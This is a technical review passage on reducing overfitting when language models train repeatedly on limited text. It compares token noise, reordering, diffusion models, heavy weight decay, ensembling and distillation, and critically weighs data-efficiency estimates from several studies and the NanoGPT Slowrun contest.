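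Reversal alone lowers the minimum loss by 0.105 nats, and offset prediction alone lowers it by 0.145. Together they lower it by 0.174, which is more than either achieves alone but less than their sum of 0.250. The gains therefore overlap, although Chen and colleagues call the effect synergy.

Token noise and offset prediction interfere with each other. Replacing 15 percent of the tokens is the best single method, and the exponential offset is the best of the other three, but combining them barely improves on ordinary training. The proposed explanation is that a model predicting several tokens ahead depends on the last few words of its input, and noise corrupts some of them. Reversal changes the order of the words but keeps them all, so the model can still solve the offset task.

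The best combination used only 5 percent replacement, with reversal and the exponential offset. Its minimum of 3.805 nats is 0.210 below the baseline. Chen and colleagues conclude that noise at this rate is too mild to disturb the offset task. One of their runs casts doubt on this, since masking 5 percent of tokens made an offset of up to 2 worse by 0.047 nats. But masking is a weaker method than replacement in their experiments, and they did not test 5 percent replacement with an offset but without reversal, so the cause of the improvement is still unclear.

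A cleaner test of the explanation would keep the amount of noise and the range of offsets the same but apply the two to separate passages. If corrupted context is the problem, adding noise only to passages with an offset of 1 should remove the interference. If the interference persists, a more likely cause is that the model has too many hard tasks and too few ordinary ones.

The later runs with 15 percent noise also show why the epoch at which validation loss reaches its minimum is a poor measure of success. The mix of 15 percent replacement, reversal and offset did not overfit until epoch 292, but its minimum loss was higher than that of 15 percent replacement alone, which reached its minimum in only 28 epochs. The mix also had the most unstable validation loss of any run.

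These losses, like the token-noise results, were measured before the final learning-rate decay. Chen and colleagues applied the decay to eight configurations, starting from the best checkpoint and training for about 20% more steps.

| Configuration | Minimum before decay (nats) | Minimum after decay (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 4.000 |
| 15% replacement | 3.841 | 3.826 |
| Right-to-left | 3.910 | 3.912 |
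| Offset 5 | 3.870 | 3.870 |
| 15% replacement + right-to-left | 3.887 | 3.884 |
| 15% replacement + offset 5 | 3.995 | 3.909 |
| Right-to-left + offset 5 | 3.841 | 3.824 |
| 5% replacement + right-to-left + offset 5 | 3.805 | 3.792 |

The ranking of the configurations hardly changed, and the three-way mix stayed best. Only the combination of 15 percent replacement and offset prediction shifted much. It improved by 0.086 nats, and its deficit against replacement alone shrank from 0.154 to 0.083 nats. Some of the interference therefore came from a learning rate that was too high for such a varied set of tasks, and corrupted context can explain at most the rest.

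After the decay, 15 percent replacement alone gains 0.174 nats over the baseline, compared with 0.208 for the best mix. Replacement alone also needs no control tokens and reached its minimum in less than half as many epochs. The mix's extra 0.034 nats is small enough to need confirming with repeated runs, especially since the mix was the best of 13 combinations.

These runs used the same weak weight decay as the runs with token noise alone. Heavy weight decay might replace much of the effect of reordering and offset prediction, as it seems to do for masking.

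### Training on several fixed orders

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) investigated why diffusion language models kept improving on repeated text when their autoregressive models overfitted. A diffusion model learns to fill in random gaps, which amounts to training on many orders of the text at once. They therefore trained autoregressive models on more than one order, increasing the number step by step.

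They first tried adding noise, training models with 140 million parameters for 50 epochs with attention dropout of 25, 50 or 75 percent or with some input tokens masked. Neither method lowered validation loss, and the models still overfitted. This conflicts with two results described earlier. Gao and colleagues stopped the rise in loss with attention dropout of 10 percent, and Chen and colleagues lowered the minimum loss by about 0.1 nats with masking.

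Differences in method may explain the conflict. Prabhudesai and colleagues only tried dropout rates at least two and a half times the rate that worked for Gao and colleagues. They also used a weaker form of masking, which stops other positions from attending to a token instead of replacing it with the usual mask symbol. The residual connection still carries the token's activations forward at its own position, so the model can probably use them to predict the very next token. In "The cat sat on", hiding "sat" this way would affect later predictions but not the prediction of "on".

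Prabhudesai and colleagues next trained models with 278 million parameters for 100 epochs, using N different orders of the text. N = 1 is ordinary training, and larger values of N add shuffled orders. They fixed all the orders before training began and gave the model one at random for each passage. Validation always used the ordinary order.

To make the shuffled orders, they numbered the positions in a passage, added Gaussian noise to each number and sorted the results. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 for the first shuffled order, 2 for the second, and so on. In one example, the model reads tokens 0, 3, 1, 2, 5 and 6 and has to predict 3, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 4. The first token always stays in place, and every other token keeps a label with its original position.

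These orders are much milder than XLNet's. With a standard deviation of 1, about a quarter of neighbouring tokens swap places. Even in the most shuffled of 16 orders, a token typically moves by about 15 places in a passage of 2,048, so the text still runs from left to right on the scale of paragraphs. Prabhudesai and colleagues also did not tell the model the position of the next target. Since the list of orders is fixed, a model could partly infer this position by recognising the order from the positions it has already read.

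Each increase in N lowered validation loss and delayed overfitting. With 16 orders, the loss after 100 epochs came close to the diffusion model's. Prabhudesai and colleagues conclude that variety in token order is a key reason diffusion models make better use of repeated text.

The experiment supports the claim that reordering reduces overfitting, but it does not show that the number of orders is responsible. Each order added to the list shuffled the text more strongly than the one before, and each addition also reduced the share of passages in ordinary order, from all of them at N = 1 to one in 16 at N = 16. After 100 epochs, a model using 16 orders has been trained on each passage in its ordinary order only about six times, while the baseline has been trained on it 100 times and had far more opportunity to memorise it. A comparison at that point therefore includes the baseline's whole rise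 in loss.

A direct test of whether variety matters would vary only the number of other orders, keeping the strength of the shuffling and the share of ordinary passages constant. If one shuffled order used for fifteen sixteenths of the passages worked as well as 15 different ones, variety would not be the cause. Chen and colleagues' reversal runs give a partial answer, because adding a single order lowered the minimum loss by 0.105 nats.

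The gain with 16 orders also weakens the idea that a useful task must stay close to ordinary prediction. Training with 16 orders helped even though only about 6 percent of passages were left ordinary, while uniform offsets left 20 percent ordinary and gave no gain. Mild shuffling may preserve more of what a model needs for ordinary prediction than long offsets do, since it keeps almost all of the nearby context.

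Weight decay was weak in this experiment too. Prabhudesai and colleagues used λ = 0.1 with a peak learning rate of 0.0002. At that rate, decay alone would take about 35,000 steps to halve a weight, but 100 epochs on 100 million tokens, the largest corpus in their main experiments, take only about 19,000 steps.

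## Whether diffusion language models really overfit less

A diffusion language model learns to restore text in which random tokens are missing. The missing tokens change every epoch, so the model rarely sees a passage with the same tokens missing twice. In 2025 two research groups reported that diffusion models keep improving on repeated text long after autoregressive models have begun to overfit. Both groups trained their autoregressive models with the usual weak weight decay. A 2026 study found that the advantage in validation loss disappears when both kinds of model use strong weight decay.

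### Training on random gaps

For each passage, masked diffusion training draws a masking rate r uniformly between 0 and 1, then replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability r. The model predicts the original tokens at the masked positions only, using the visible tokens on both sides. Suppose r is 0.5 and the masks fall on "cat", "on" and "mat" in "The cat sat on the mat". The model reads "The ■ sat ■ the ■" and predicts each missing word without seeing the other two. For a passage of T tokens, the loss is

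loss = 1/(r × T) × Σ −ln p(token t | visible tokens), summed over the masked positions

Dividing by r makes up for the varying number of masks. In the example, each of the three losses counts double, so together they have the same weight as losses on all six words of the passage.

A diffusion model has no fixed direction, unlike an autoregressive model, even one trained with token masking. To write text, it starts from a row of masks, fills them all in, masks some of its guesses again, and repeats this with fewer masks each time.

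### An upper bound and an exact loss

An autoregressive model gives a passage one exact probability, so its loss is exact. A diffusion model can fill in a passage of T tokens in any of T! orders, and each order may give a different probability. If the model picks an order at random, the true probability of the passage is the average over all of them. There are too many orders to calculate this average exactly.

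The training loss averages the logarithms instead. Because r is uniform, a masked token is equally likely to be predicted from any number of the other tokens, from none to all T − 1, just like a token at a random place in a random order. On average, the diffusion loss therefore equals the mean of −ln p over all orders, which is never lower than the exact loss, −ln of the mean probability. If two orders give a passage probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, the mean of their losses is 3.91 nats, but the exact loss is −ln 0.025, or 3.69 nats.

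The reported loss is thus an upper bound. A diffusion model with a lower reported loss than an autoregressive model predicts the text better, but a slightly higher loss is inconclusive. The bound is exact only when every order gives the same probability, and nobody has measured how loose it is in these experiments. In their scaling study of diffusion models, Ni and colleagues fitted a lowest possible loss of 2.41 nats, against 1.69 in the Chinchilla law, and attributed the difference to the bound. But the two fits come from different text, which could also explain the difference.

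### The argument for diffusion models

The case that autoregressive training is missing something has four parts:

1. Diffusion models resist overfitting on repeated text much better than autoregressive models do.
2. The experiments that found this compared the two kinds of model fairly.
3. The cause is random masking, or the variety of prediction orders that masking creates.
4. Autoregressive models could therefore improve by borrowing it.

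### Evidence from repeated text

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 diffusion and 100 autoregressive language models on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 nats after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. The best diffusion model used 1.2 × 10^20 operations, about 29 times as many as the best autoregressive model. After one epoch at the model size recommended for single-epoch training, the diffusion model's loss was 10.65 nats, compared with 7.07 for the autoregressive model.

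They fitted the effective-data formula to both kinds of model. The constant S, which sets how quickly repetition loses its value, came out at about 30 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion models. They then used the fitted laws to estimate the compute at which diffusion overtakes:

critical compute ≈ 192 × U^2.174

| Unique tokens | Critical compute (operations) |
|---|---|
| 25 million | 2.3 × 10^18 |
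| 50 million | 1.0 × 10^19 |
| 100 million | 4.7 × 10^19 |

Each doubling of the text raises the threshold about 4.5 times, so diffusion pays off only when compute is very plentiful relative to text.

The formula does not extrapolate well. For 1 billion unique tokens it gives a crossover at 7 × 10^21 operations, but in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw diffusion models with 1 billion parameters overtake autoregressive models within 6 × 10^20. They judged the models by benchmark accuracy instead of loss, which may explain part of the difference.

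In their main experiment, 1-billion-parameter models were each trained on 96 billion tokens in total, of which 0.5 to 96 billion were unique. Autoregressive models did better when most of the text was unique, but diffusion models overtook them when little of it was. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens matched an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion, which is the source of the claim that diffusion models are more than three times as data-efficient. Another diffusion model, trained on 1 billion tokens for 480 epochs, scored 56 percent on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, against 41 percent for the autoregressive model.

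With 1 billion unique tokens, increasing model size from 1 to 8 billion parameters made the autoregressive models worse and the diffusion models better. Kim and colleagues saw a similar problem with large autoregressive models, but it went away when they tuned weight decay for each model size.

### Later overfitting

Diffusion models eventually overfit. When Ni and colleagues extended training to 1,000 epochs, validation loss began to rise, sooner for larger models and later for larger corpora. Their scaling study of more than 20,000 runs found that the epoch with the lowest validation loss grows roughly as U^0.39 / N^0.55, where U is the number of unique tokens and N the number of parameters. For 100 million unique tokens and 400 million parameters, the fitted law predicts epoch 175.

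Xu and colleagues repeated Prabhudesai and colleagues' diffusion recipe on a different web corpus of 100 million tokens. They also searched for the best number of epochs for autoregressive models with the same weak weight decay, λ = 0.1.

| Parameters | Best epoch, autoregressive | Best epoch, diffusion | Epoch predicted by the diffusion law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141 million | 16 | 789 | 310 |
| 257 million | 8 | 483 | 220 |
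| 664 million | 32 | 141 | 130 |

The two smaller diffusion models were still improving near the end of their planned 800 and 500 epochs. The largest reached its lowest loss less than a third of the way through its planned training, and that loss was higher than the 257-million-parameter model's. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no overfitting in their diffusion models, but these results show that their finding does not hold for every corpus.

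A model's validation loss can also reach its minimum late because the model learns slowly. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained an autoregressive model and a diffusion model on 50 million tokens of simple stories. The autoregressive model began to overfit after about 4.6 epochs, while the diffusion model was still improving when training stopped at 6.6. The diffusion model had also learned more slowly throughout, so the run was too short to show whether it resists overfitting or would have overfit later.

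Prabhudesai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute to match an autoregressive model on fresh text. Learning that much more slowly could explain the delay at 664 million parameters, where the minimum came about four times later, but not the delays of 49 and 60 times at the smaller sizes. The evidence therefore supports the claim that diffusion models overfit later, although the epoch counts exaggerate the benefit.

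### Whether the comparison was fair

Both groups trained the two kinds of model with the same settings, which earlier researchers had chosen for autoregressive models, and argued that this favoured the autoregressive side. That is plausible for the learning rate, but the earlier researchers mostly trained for one or a few epochs, when there is little overfitting to prevent. Diffusion training adds noise to every passage, while the autoregressive models had little besides λ = 0.1 to limit overfitting.

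Compute was also unequal. In the final version of their paper, Prabhudesai and colleagues matched it by training an autoregressive model for as many epochs as the diffusion model, but the diffusion model still scored highest on eight of nine benchmarks. The extra epochs mostly gave the autoregressive model more time to overfit, and a developer with that much compute would have changed its regularisation first. Under Lovelace and colleagues' laws, λ = 1.0 is the better choice for 100 million unique tokens from about 1.1 × 10^18 operations, roughly a fortieth of the compute at which diffusion overtakes.

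### The claim about 3 billion and 36 trillion tokens

Gao and colleagues claim in their introduction that a diffusion model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 3 billion unique tokens, can outperform a counterpart trained on 36 trillion. The counterpart appears to be Qwen3-0.6B, a published model whose architecture they copied. If this is true, the diffusion model would have needed one twelve-thousandth as much unique text and 1 percent as many training tokens in total, counting repeats over 120 epochs.

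Their results do not support this. They name Qwen3-0.6B as a baseline but report no score for it, and they do not say which benchmarks the diffusion model won on. Their results table covers six benchmarks and includes only models they trained on the same 3 billion tokens.

| Model | Average accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive, λ = 0.1 | 46.83 |
| Autoregressive, masked input | 47.98 |
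| Diffusion | 48.08 |
| Autoregressive, λ = 0.5 | 49.95 |
| Autoregressive, feed-forward dropout of 0.1 | 51.30 |

The diffusion model beat the plain autoregressive model by 1.25 points on average, scoring higher on four benchmarks and lower on two. With stronger weight decay or dropout, the autoregressive model beat the diffusion model. The experiment suggests that ordinary regularisation helps more than switching to diffusion, and it provides no evidence for the comparison with 36 trillion tokens.

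### Both models with heavy weight decay

Xu and colleagues tested directly whether weak regularisation explained the gap. They compared their autoregressive models, trained with λ = 0.1 and with tuned, heavy decay, with diffusion models of the same sizes trained on the same 100 million tokens. For the diffusion models with heavy decay, they reused the λ tuned for the autoregressive ones (0.8 for the smallest size and 1.6 for the other two) and kept Prabhudesai and colleagues' other settings.

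| Parameters | Autoregressive, λ = 0.1 | Diffusion, λ = 0.1 | Autoregressive, heavy λ | Diffusion, heavy λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 million | 3.945 | 3.647 | 3.471 | 3.579 |
| 257 million | 3.880 | 3.603 | 3.422 | 3.484 |
| 664 million | 3.822 | 3.680 | 3.367 | 3.388 |

With weight decay λ = 0.1, the diffusion models had the lower loss at every size, by 0.28 nats at 257 million parameters. With heavy weight decay, the autoregressive models had the lower loss at every size, by 0.06 nats at 257 million parameters and 0.02 at 664 million. Heavy weight decay helped the diffusion models too, and the gain grew with size from 0.07 to 0.29 nats.

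The autoregressive lead is too small to show that diffusion is worse. The diffusion losses are upper bounds, so the exact losses could be lower than the autoregressive ones. Weight decay was also weaker for the diffusion models, even though both kinds of model used the same λ, because shrinkage depends on λ times the learning rate. The diffusion models had a peak learning rate of 0.0002, while the autoregressive models used 0.001 or 0.003. At each step, the diffusion weights shrank a fifth as fast at the two larger sizes and a fifteenth as fast at the smallest, where diffusion trailed by the most. Tuning the decay for diffusion might close the gap.

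Xu and colleagues reported the loss at the best epoch of each diffusion run but at the end of each autoregressive run, which favoured diffusion. Taken together, the results suggest that the two kinds of model reach roughly equal loss, but the diffusion models needed runs of 500 to 800 epochs to get there, compared with 16 or 32 for the autoregressive models.

Some of the autoregressive models' gain may also come from the higher learning rates in the tuned recipe. Still, the earlier autoregressive models were badly tuned for repeated text, and weak regularisation was probably the main fault, so the comparison with diffusion models was unfair in the most important respect.

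This reply measures only validation loss, on one corpus of 100 million tokens, with models of up to 664 million parameters. Ni and colleagues found their largest gains in benchmark accuracy, using larger models and at least five times as much unique text. Gao and colleagues' table suggests that better regularisation would shrink those gains too, but no one has repeated Ni and colleagues' experiment with heavy weight decay.

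### Masking, order and what autoregressive models can borrow

Experiments on the cause of diffusion's advantage have given conflicting results. Gao and colleagues masked the input of a model but kept the ordinary next-token loss. Its validation loss and accuracy were nearly identical to those of full diffusion, and they concluded that masking accounts for almost all of the advantage. Ni and colleagues masked between 10 and 90 percent of the input of autoregressive models and found that 10 percent worked best but still fell well short of diffusion. Prabhudesai and colleagues got no benefit from masking. They came close to diffusion only by shuffling the order of the text, and that experiment also changed how much ordinary text the model saw.

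The three groups masked text in different ways, which may explain much of their disagreement. Gao and colleagues varied the masking rate from passage to passage, as diffusion training does, while Ni and colleagues kept it fixed within each run. The effects of masking and prediction order are also hard to separate in a diffusion model, because training on random masks amounts to training on random prediction orders.

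All three groups ran these tests with weak weight decay, so their results show what can replace missing regularisation, and masking clearly can. With λ = 0.1, Xu and colleagues' diffusion models avoided the early overfitting of the autoregressive models and reached a much lower loss.

Autoregressive models gain much less from masking once weight decay is heavy. When Xu and colleagues added a masked copy of each passage to autoregressive training, the loss fell by a further 0.006 to 0.03 nats. At the three sizes where they trained both kinds of model, the autoregressive models with the masked copy also had a lower reported loss than the heavily regularised diffusion models, by 0.11 nats at 141 million parameters and 0.06 at 664 million. Masking therefore provides a benefit that weight decay does not, but an autoregressive model can get it while still generating text in the usual way.

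## How much extra data the gains are worth

Data efficiency is the factor by which a reference method's unique data would have to grow for it to match a better method's validation loss. A data efficiency of 2 at 200 million tokens means that the reference method would need 400 million tokens to reach the same loss.

### From a loss to a multiplier

Kim and colleagues calculate it in three steps. They train the reference method on several amounts of unique text and fit a curve to the losses:

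L = E + A/U^α

They then find U_eq, the point where this curve reaches the new method's loss, and divide it by the unique tokens U that the new method used. The constant A cancels, which leaves

data efficiency = U_eq/U = ((L_ref − E) / (L_new − E))^(1/α)

where L_ref and L_new are the two methods' losses on the same corpus.

Kim and colleagues' reference is the standard recipe with λ = 0.1, which they retuned on corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens. Its best loss at 200 million tokens was 3.75 nats, and the limit for the recipe with heavy weight decay was 3.43. The curves they fitted to their recipes all had E between 1.89 and 1.96 and α between 0.23 and 0.24, so 1.93 and 0.235 are close enough for a calculation by hand. The losses above E are then 1.82 and 1.50. Their ratio is 1.21, which raised to the power 1/0.235 gives about 2.3, and the paper reports 2.29.

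Because the exponent is above 4, small differences in loss produce large multipliers, and small errors are amplified too. The limit varies by up to 0.02 nats between random seeds, and shifting it by that much in either direction changes the multiplier to about 2.15 or 2.4.

| Method at 200 million unique tokens | Data efficiency |
|---|---|
| Best single model trained, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 |
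| Limit for a single model of unlimited size | 2.29 |
| Best ensemble trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75 |
| Limit for unlimited models of unlimited size | 5.17 |

The figures 2.09 and 3.75 describe actual models. The 5.17 depends on a chain of fits: a curve over the number of models at each model size, another curve through the limits of those curves, and the reference curve. Kim and colleagues tested some of these fits but not the whole chain, and they advise treating the limits as rough estimates.

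They also expect the gain to persist on larger corpora, because the curves for their recipes have nearly the same E and α, which makes the ratio constant. At 200 million tokens, a factor of 5.17 corresponds to about 1 billion tokens, well inside the range of the reference runs. At 1.6 billion, it corresponds to more than 8 billion, five times the largest corpus they trained the reference on.

### Averaging several models

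The larger gains in the table come from ensembling, which means training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Kim and colleagues' models differ only in their random initial weights and the order of their training text. The ensemble averages the models' scores for each possible next token, then converts the averages to probabilities. With K models, each prediction takes K times as much compute as with one model.

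On 200 million tokens, the best single model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57 nats. An ensemble of three such models got below 3.43, the estimated lowest loss for a single model of any size. But an ensemble of models with 150 million parameters would stay above 3.43, however many models it included.

In nearly all of Kim and colleagues' tests, the best settings for a member used twice as many epochs and half as much weight decay as the best settings for a model used alone. The table compares the two sets of settings at 300 million parameters. The rows for one model and for the limit come from their runs and fits. The rows in between assume that the loss above the limit shrinks as 1/K, which is close to what they observed.

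| Members | 16 epochs, λ = 1.6 | 32 epochs, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.57 | 3.71 |
| 3 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| 8 | 3.37 | 3.33 |
| Unlimited | 3.34 | 3.27 |

A single model trained with the second group of settings has a loss 0.14 nats higher than one trained with the single-model settings, because it overfits more. But ensembles of about three or more members do better with the second group. With eight members, the measured loss was 3.32, which is lower than the limit for an ensemble of any size with the single-model settings.

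The theory of Yang and colleagues, which attributes the late rise in loss to growing disagreement between models, accounts for this. Averaging K models divides the part of the loss due to disagreement by K. Heavy weight decay presumably limits that part too, but it also makes the models fit the useful patterns less fully. Once averaging has removed most of the disagreement, members can train for longer with weaker decay. The theory also predicts that, as the ensemble grows, the best training time grows in proportion to K if the target depends mainly on the strongest patterns in the data, but stops growing if the weaker patterns matter more.

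Yang and colleagues also found this benefit in language models. Four models averaged together had a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model of twice the width trained with the same compute.

Kim and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which several features of the text are each enough to predict the next token. A single model tends to learn only one of them, and separately trained models happen to learn different ones. This implies that the models in an ensemble must learn independently for averaging their predictions to help. In an early experiment, Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly as if they were one, and the loss was only 0.02 nats lower than a single model's. Averaging the weights of separately trained models, instead of their predictions, gave benchmark results close to guessing.

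### Putting the ensemble into one model

Developers who don't want to run eight models for every prediction can use distillation, which trains a single student model to imitate a stronger teacher. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without prompts, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on nine parts generated text to one part real text. The student's loss was 3.36 nats, so it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model.

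Although the student takes little compute to run, producing it took a lot. The eight teachers read the corpus 32 times each, and the student processed the equivalent of another 160 epochs. The total of 416 epochs is 26 times the 16 that the best ordinary model needed, not counting the compute used to generate the text.

Distillation worked even without an ensemble. A single teacher had a loss of 3.71, and a student of the same size reached 3.44 when it trained on equal amounts of real and generated text. When it trained on generated text alone, its loss was 4.07, worse than the teacher's. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that treats the student as an implicit ensemble of its teacher and its own new initialisation. This fits the need for real text, since the student has to learn something the teacher did not.

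### A scaling law for scarce text

Kim and colleagues measured every gain against a baseline with weak weight decay. Xu and colleagues asked how much their masked copy adds when a developer already uses heavy decay. To build a reference curve for heavy decay, they trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million tokens, and tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs for each of the 20 combinations.

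The Chinchilla law does not fit these runs well. Its additive form implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Fitted to the 20 runs, with unique tokens in place of training tokens, it puts the gain from going from 100 to 400 million tokens at 0.35 nats for every size. In the runs themselves the gain grew with model size, because a small model lacks the capacity to use the extra text. The law that Xu and colleagues propose instead, SoftQ, puts it at 0.26 nats for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest:

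L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The formula comes from modelling language as a long list of skills, where the k-th most common skill is needed at a rate proportional to 1/k^(1+α). A model learns the common skills first. Once it has learned n of them, its remaining loss comes from the rest, whose rates add up to about 1/n^α. With plentiful text, n grows in proportion to the number of parameters. With a very large model, n grows until the next skill is too rare in the corpus to learn, so n^(1+α) is proportional to U. SoftQ combines the two limits, and the constant ρ sets how sharp the transition between them is.

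The table shows each law's typical error in nats. For the middle column, Xu and colleagues left out the runs on 400 million tokens when fitting the laws, then used the laws to predict those runs.

| Law | All 20 runs | Predicted runs on 400 million tokens | Kim and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla form | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Effective data and parameters | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
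| SoftQ with ρ fixed at 1 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

SoftQ has as many constants as the Chinchilla law, so extra flexibility does not explain its lead. However, its fitted constants change a lot depending on which runs are used. The estimate of E, the lowest possible loss, is 0.31 nats on Xu and colleagues' full set of runs, almost 0 when the largest corpus is left out, and 2.44 on Kim and colleagues' runs. SoftQ is therefore useful for interpolating between runs but unreliable for predicting what would happen with unlimited text.

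For an infinitely large model, the fitted law reduces to a curve in U alone, with U in billions:

L = 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125

Xu and colleagues estimated a limit of 2.956 nats for models trained with the masked copy on 200 million tokens. The curve reaches that loss at 268 million tokens, so the masked copy has a data efficiency of 1.34. The same calculation gives 1.28 at 300 million tokens and 1.29 at 400 million, and they summarise the gain as about 1.3. At 100 million tokens, where they tuned the method, the data efficiency is only 1.06.

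The estimate depends as much on the scaling law as on the corpus. At 200 million tokens, it is 1.06 with the Chinchilla form, 1.40 with effective data and parameters, and 1.47 with ρ fixed at 1. At 100 million tokens, the Chinchilla form gives about 0.7, which would mean that the masked copy wasted text, although it lowered the loss in every matched run.

Much of the 1.34 also comes from Xu and colleagues extrapolating the two sides differently, with SoftQ for the reference and a separate power law for the masked copy. At 1.4 billion parameters and 200 million tokens, the fitted curves are 0.04 nats apart, but at unlimited size the gap grows to 0.10 nats. At 1.4 billion parameters, the same curves give a data efficiency of about 1.13, which is the safer figure for models of the sizes they trained.

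### A contest on 100 million tokens

The largest published multipliers come from the NanoGPT Slowrun contest, which uses 100 million tokens of FineWeb. qlabs-eng divide the contest into four tracks. Three allow 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, and the unlimited track allows up to 64 of these GPUs for a week. The first entry combined λ = 1.6 with dropout of 0.1.

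On 19 March 2026, qlabs-eng announced a data efficiency of 10, meaning that an ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on the 100 million tokens, had matched a standard model trained on 1 billion. By May 2026, the lowest loss in the unlimited track was 3.001, set on 23 April by a larger ensemble that took 68 hours on 32 GPUs.

The standard model here is nanochat, a small open-source language-model project that the contest's code builds on. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives nanochat's best loss at eleven corpus sizes and connects these points with straight lines. The loss is 4.73 nats with 100 million tokens, 3.37 with 400 million, 3.05 with 1 billion and 2.89 with 2 billion. The table uses these lines to convert several results on 100 million tokens into data efficiency.

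| Result on 100 million tokens | Loss (nats) | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 1 epoch | 3.802 | 2.3 |
| First Slowrun entry, one model | 3.402 | 3.9 |
| One model, 4 epochs | 3.365 | 4.0 |
| Eight copies of the first entry, averaged | 3.264 | 5.2 |
| Best one-hour entry, April 2026 | 3.195 | 6.1 |
| Eight models, 32 epochs each, averaged | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0, 256 epochs | 3.003 | 12.0 |
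| q0, 960 epochs | 2.987 | 12.9 |

Nanochat is a weak reference. Mandal and colleagues' own model reached 3.80 nats after a single epoch, 0.93 below nanochat on the same amount of text, which already counts as a data efficiency of 2.3. Four epochs of ordinary training raise the data efficiency to 4.0, before any averaging. The data efficiency of 10 therefore comes partly from repeating the text and from a better architecture and training recipe, not only from ensembling.

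Multipliers also rise faster as the loss gets lower, because nanochat's loss curve flattens. Lowering the loss from 4.0 to 3.9 nats increases the equivalent corpus size by 6 percent, but lowering it from 3.1 to 3.0 increases it by 40 percent.

### Many models from a few runs

Mandal and colleagues' method, q0, reduces the compute needed for ensembling by collecting many members from each training run. The learning rate starts high, falls over two epochs, and then jumps back up. At the end of each cycle, when the model has settled, the method saves a copy, called a snapshot. The jump then moves the weights away from that point, so successive snapshots differ. Weight decay rises as the learning rate falls, from 70 percent of its peak value of 1.3 to the full value. Two parallel runs of 128 epochs produce 128 snapshots in total.

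After a warm-up of eight cycles, each snapshot also learns from the one before it:

loss = (1 − a) × ordinary loss + a × T² × KL(previous snapshot, current model)

The KL term measures how far the current model's probabilities are from the previous snapshot's. T = 1.2 flattens both sets of probabilities slightly, and a = 0.45 sets the weight of imitation. The previous snapshot was trained on the same text, but its probabilities add information the text lacks about which wrong tokens were nearly right.

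Finally, the method fits a weight for each snapshot by minimising the loss of the weighted mixture on about 132,000 tokens kept out of both training and validation. When the mixture is limited to eight snapshots, only two of them are among the eight that perform best alone. The fitted weights favour some snapshots that are worse alone but whose errors differ from the others'.

For comparison, Mandal and colleagues trained eight models separately for 32 epochs each, 256 epochs in total, and averaged them. The ensemble's loss was 3.048 nats, which q0 matched after about 56 epochs. After 256 epochs, q0 reached 3.003. It saves proportionally less compute than epochs, because the imitation term requires an extra pass through the previous snapshot. Without imitation, q0's loss was 3.028, so imitation accounts for a little over half of its lead over the ensemble.

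When the training budget is small, training one model works better than splitting the epochs among several. With four epochs in total, one model reached a loss of 3.365 nats. Two models trained for two epochs each reached 3.501 together, and four models trained for one epoch each reached 3.687. The separate models had each learned too little for averaging to help. Saving four snapshots during the last of four epochs worked best, at 3.326.

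### Tuning to the validation set

Every Slowrun entrant sees the validation loss and keeps the changes that lower it. After enough attempts, some of the improvement may be luck on that validation set, in which case the loss on fresh text from the same source would be higher. Kim and colleagues used a fixed set of 4 million tokens for all their tuning, so the same objection applies to their results.

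The effect is probably small next to the total gain. Losses on single tokens vary by roughly 3 nats. Mandal and colleagues use a validation set of 10 million tokens, so the average loss has a random error of about 0.001 nats, or a few times that because tokens in the same document are related. The unlimited track's loss has fallen by 0.4 nats, which is too much for luck on the validation set to explain.

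It could explain some individual improvements, and so could random variation between training runs. Kim and colleagues found that the loss of a 300-million-parameter model varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.008 nats. In the one-hour track, 9 of the 19 improvements up to late April 2026 were smaller than that. Ensembles vary less, and Mandal and colleagues found that repeated runs of their ensemble agreed to within about 0.001.

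In q0, the Q Labs researchers who organise the contest answer part of the objection by fitting the members' weights on separate text, but they chose the number of members by validation loss. They also report gains on benchmarks that play no part in the contest's ranking. Kim and colleagues saw gains on benchmarks too, which they ran only after they had finished choosing their recipes. These results make it unlikely that the gains exist only on the validation set.

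To test whether the recipes are tuned too closely to 100 million tokens of English web text, someone would have to run one unchanged on a different corpus of a different size. Fresh validation text would not be enough.

### Why the multipliers do not combine

The table lists the main estimates with the reference behind each.

| Estimate | Unique tokens | Reference | Unlimited model size assumed | Data efficiency |
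|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, single model | 200 million | λ = 0.1, tuned epochs | no | 2.09 |
| Kim and colleagues, five models | 200 million | λ = 0.1, tuned epochs | no | 3.75 |
| Kim and colleagues, limit | 200 million | λ = 0.1, tuned epochs | yes | 5.17 |
| Xu and colleagues, masked copy | 200 million | heavy λ, tuned epochs | yes | 1.34 |
| Mandal and colleagues, q0 | 100 million | nanochat | no | 12.9 |

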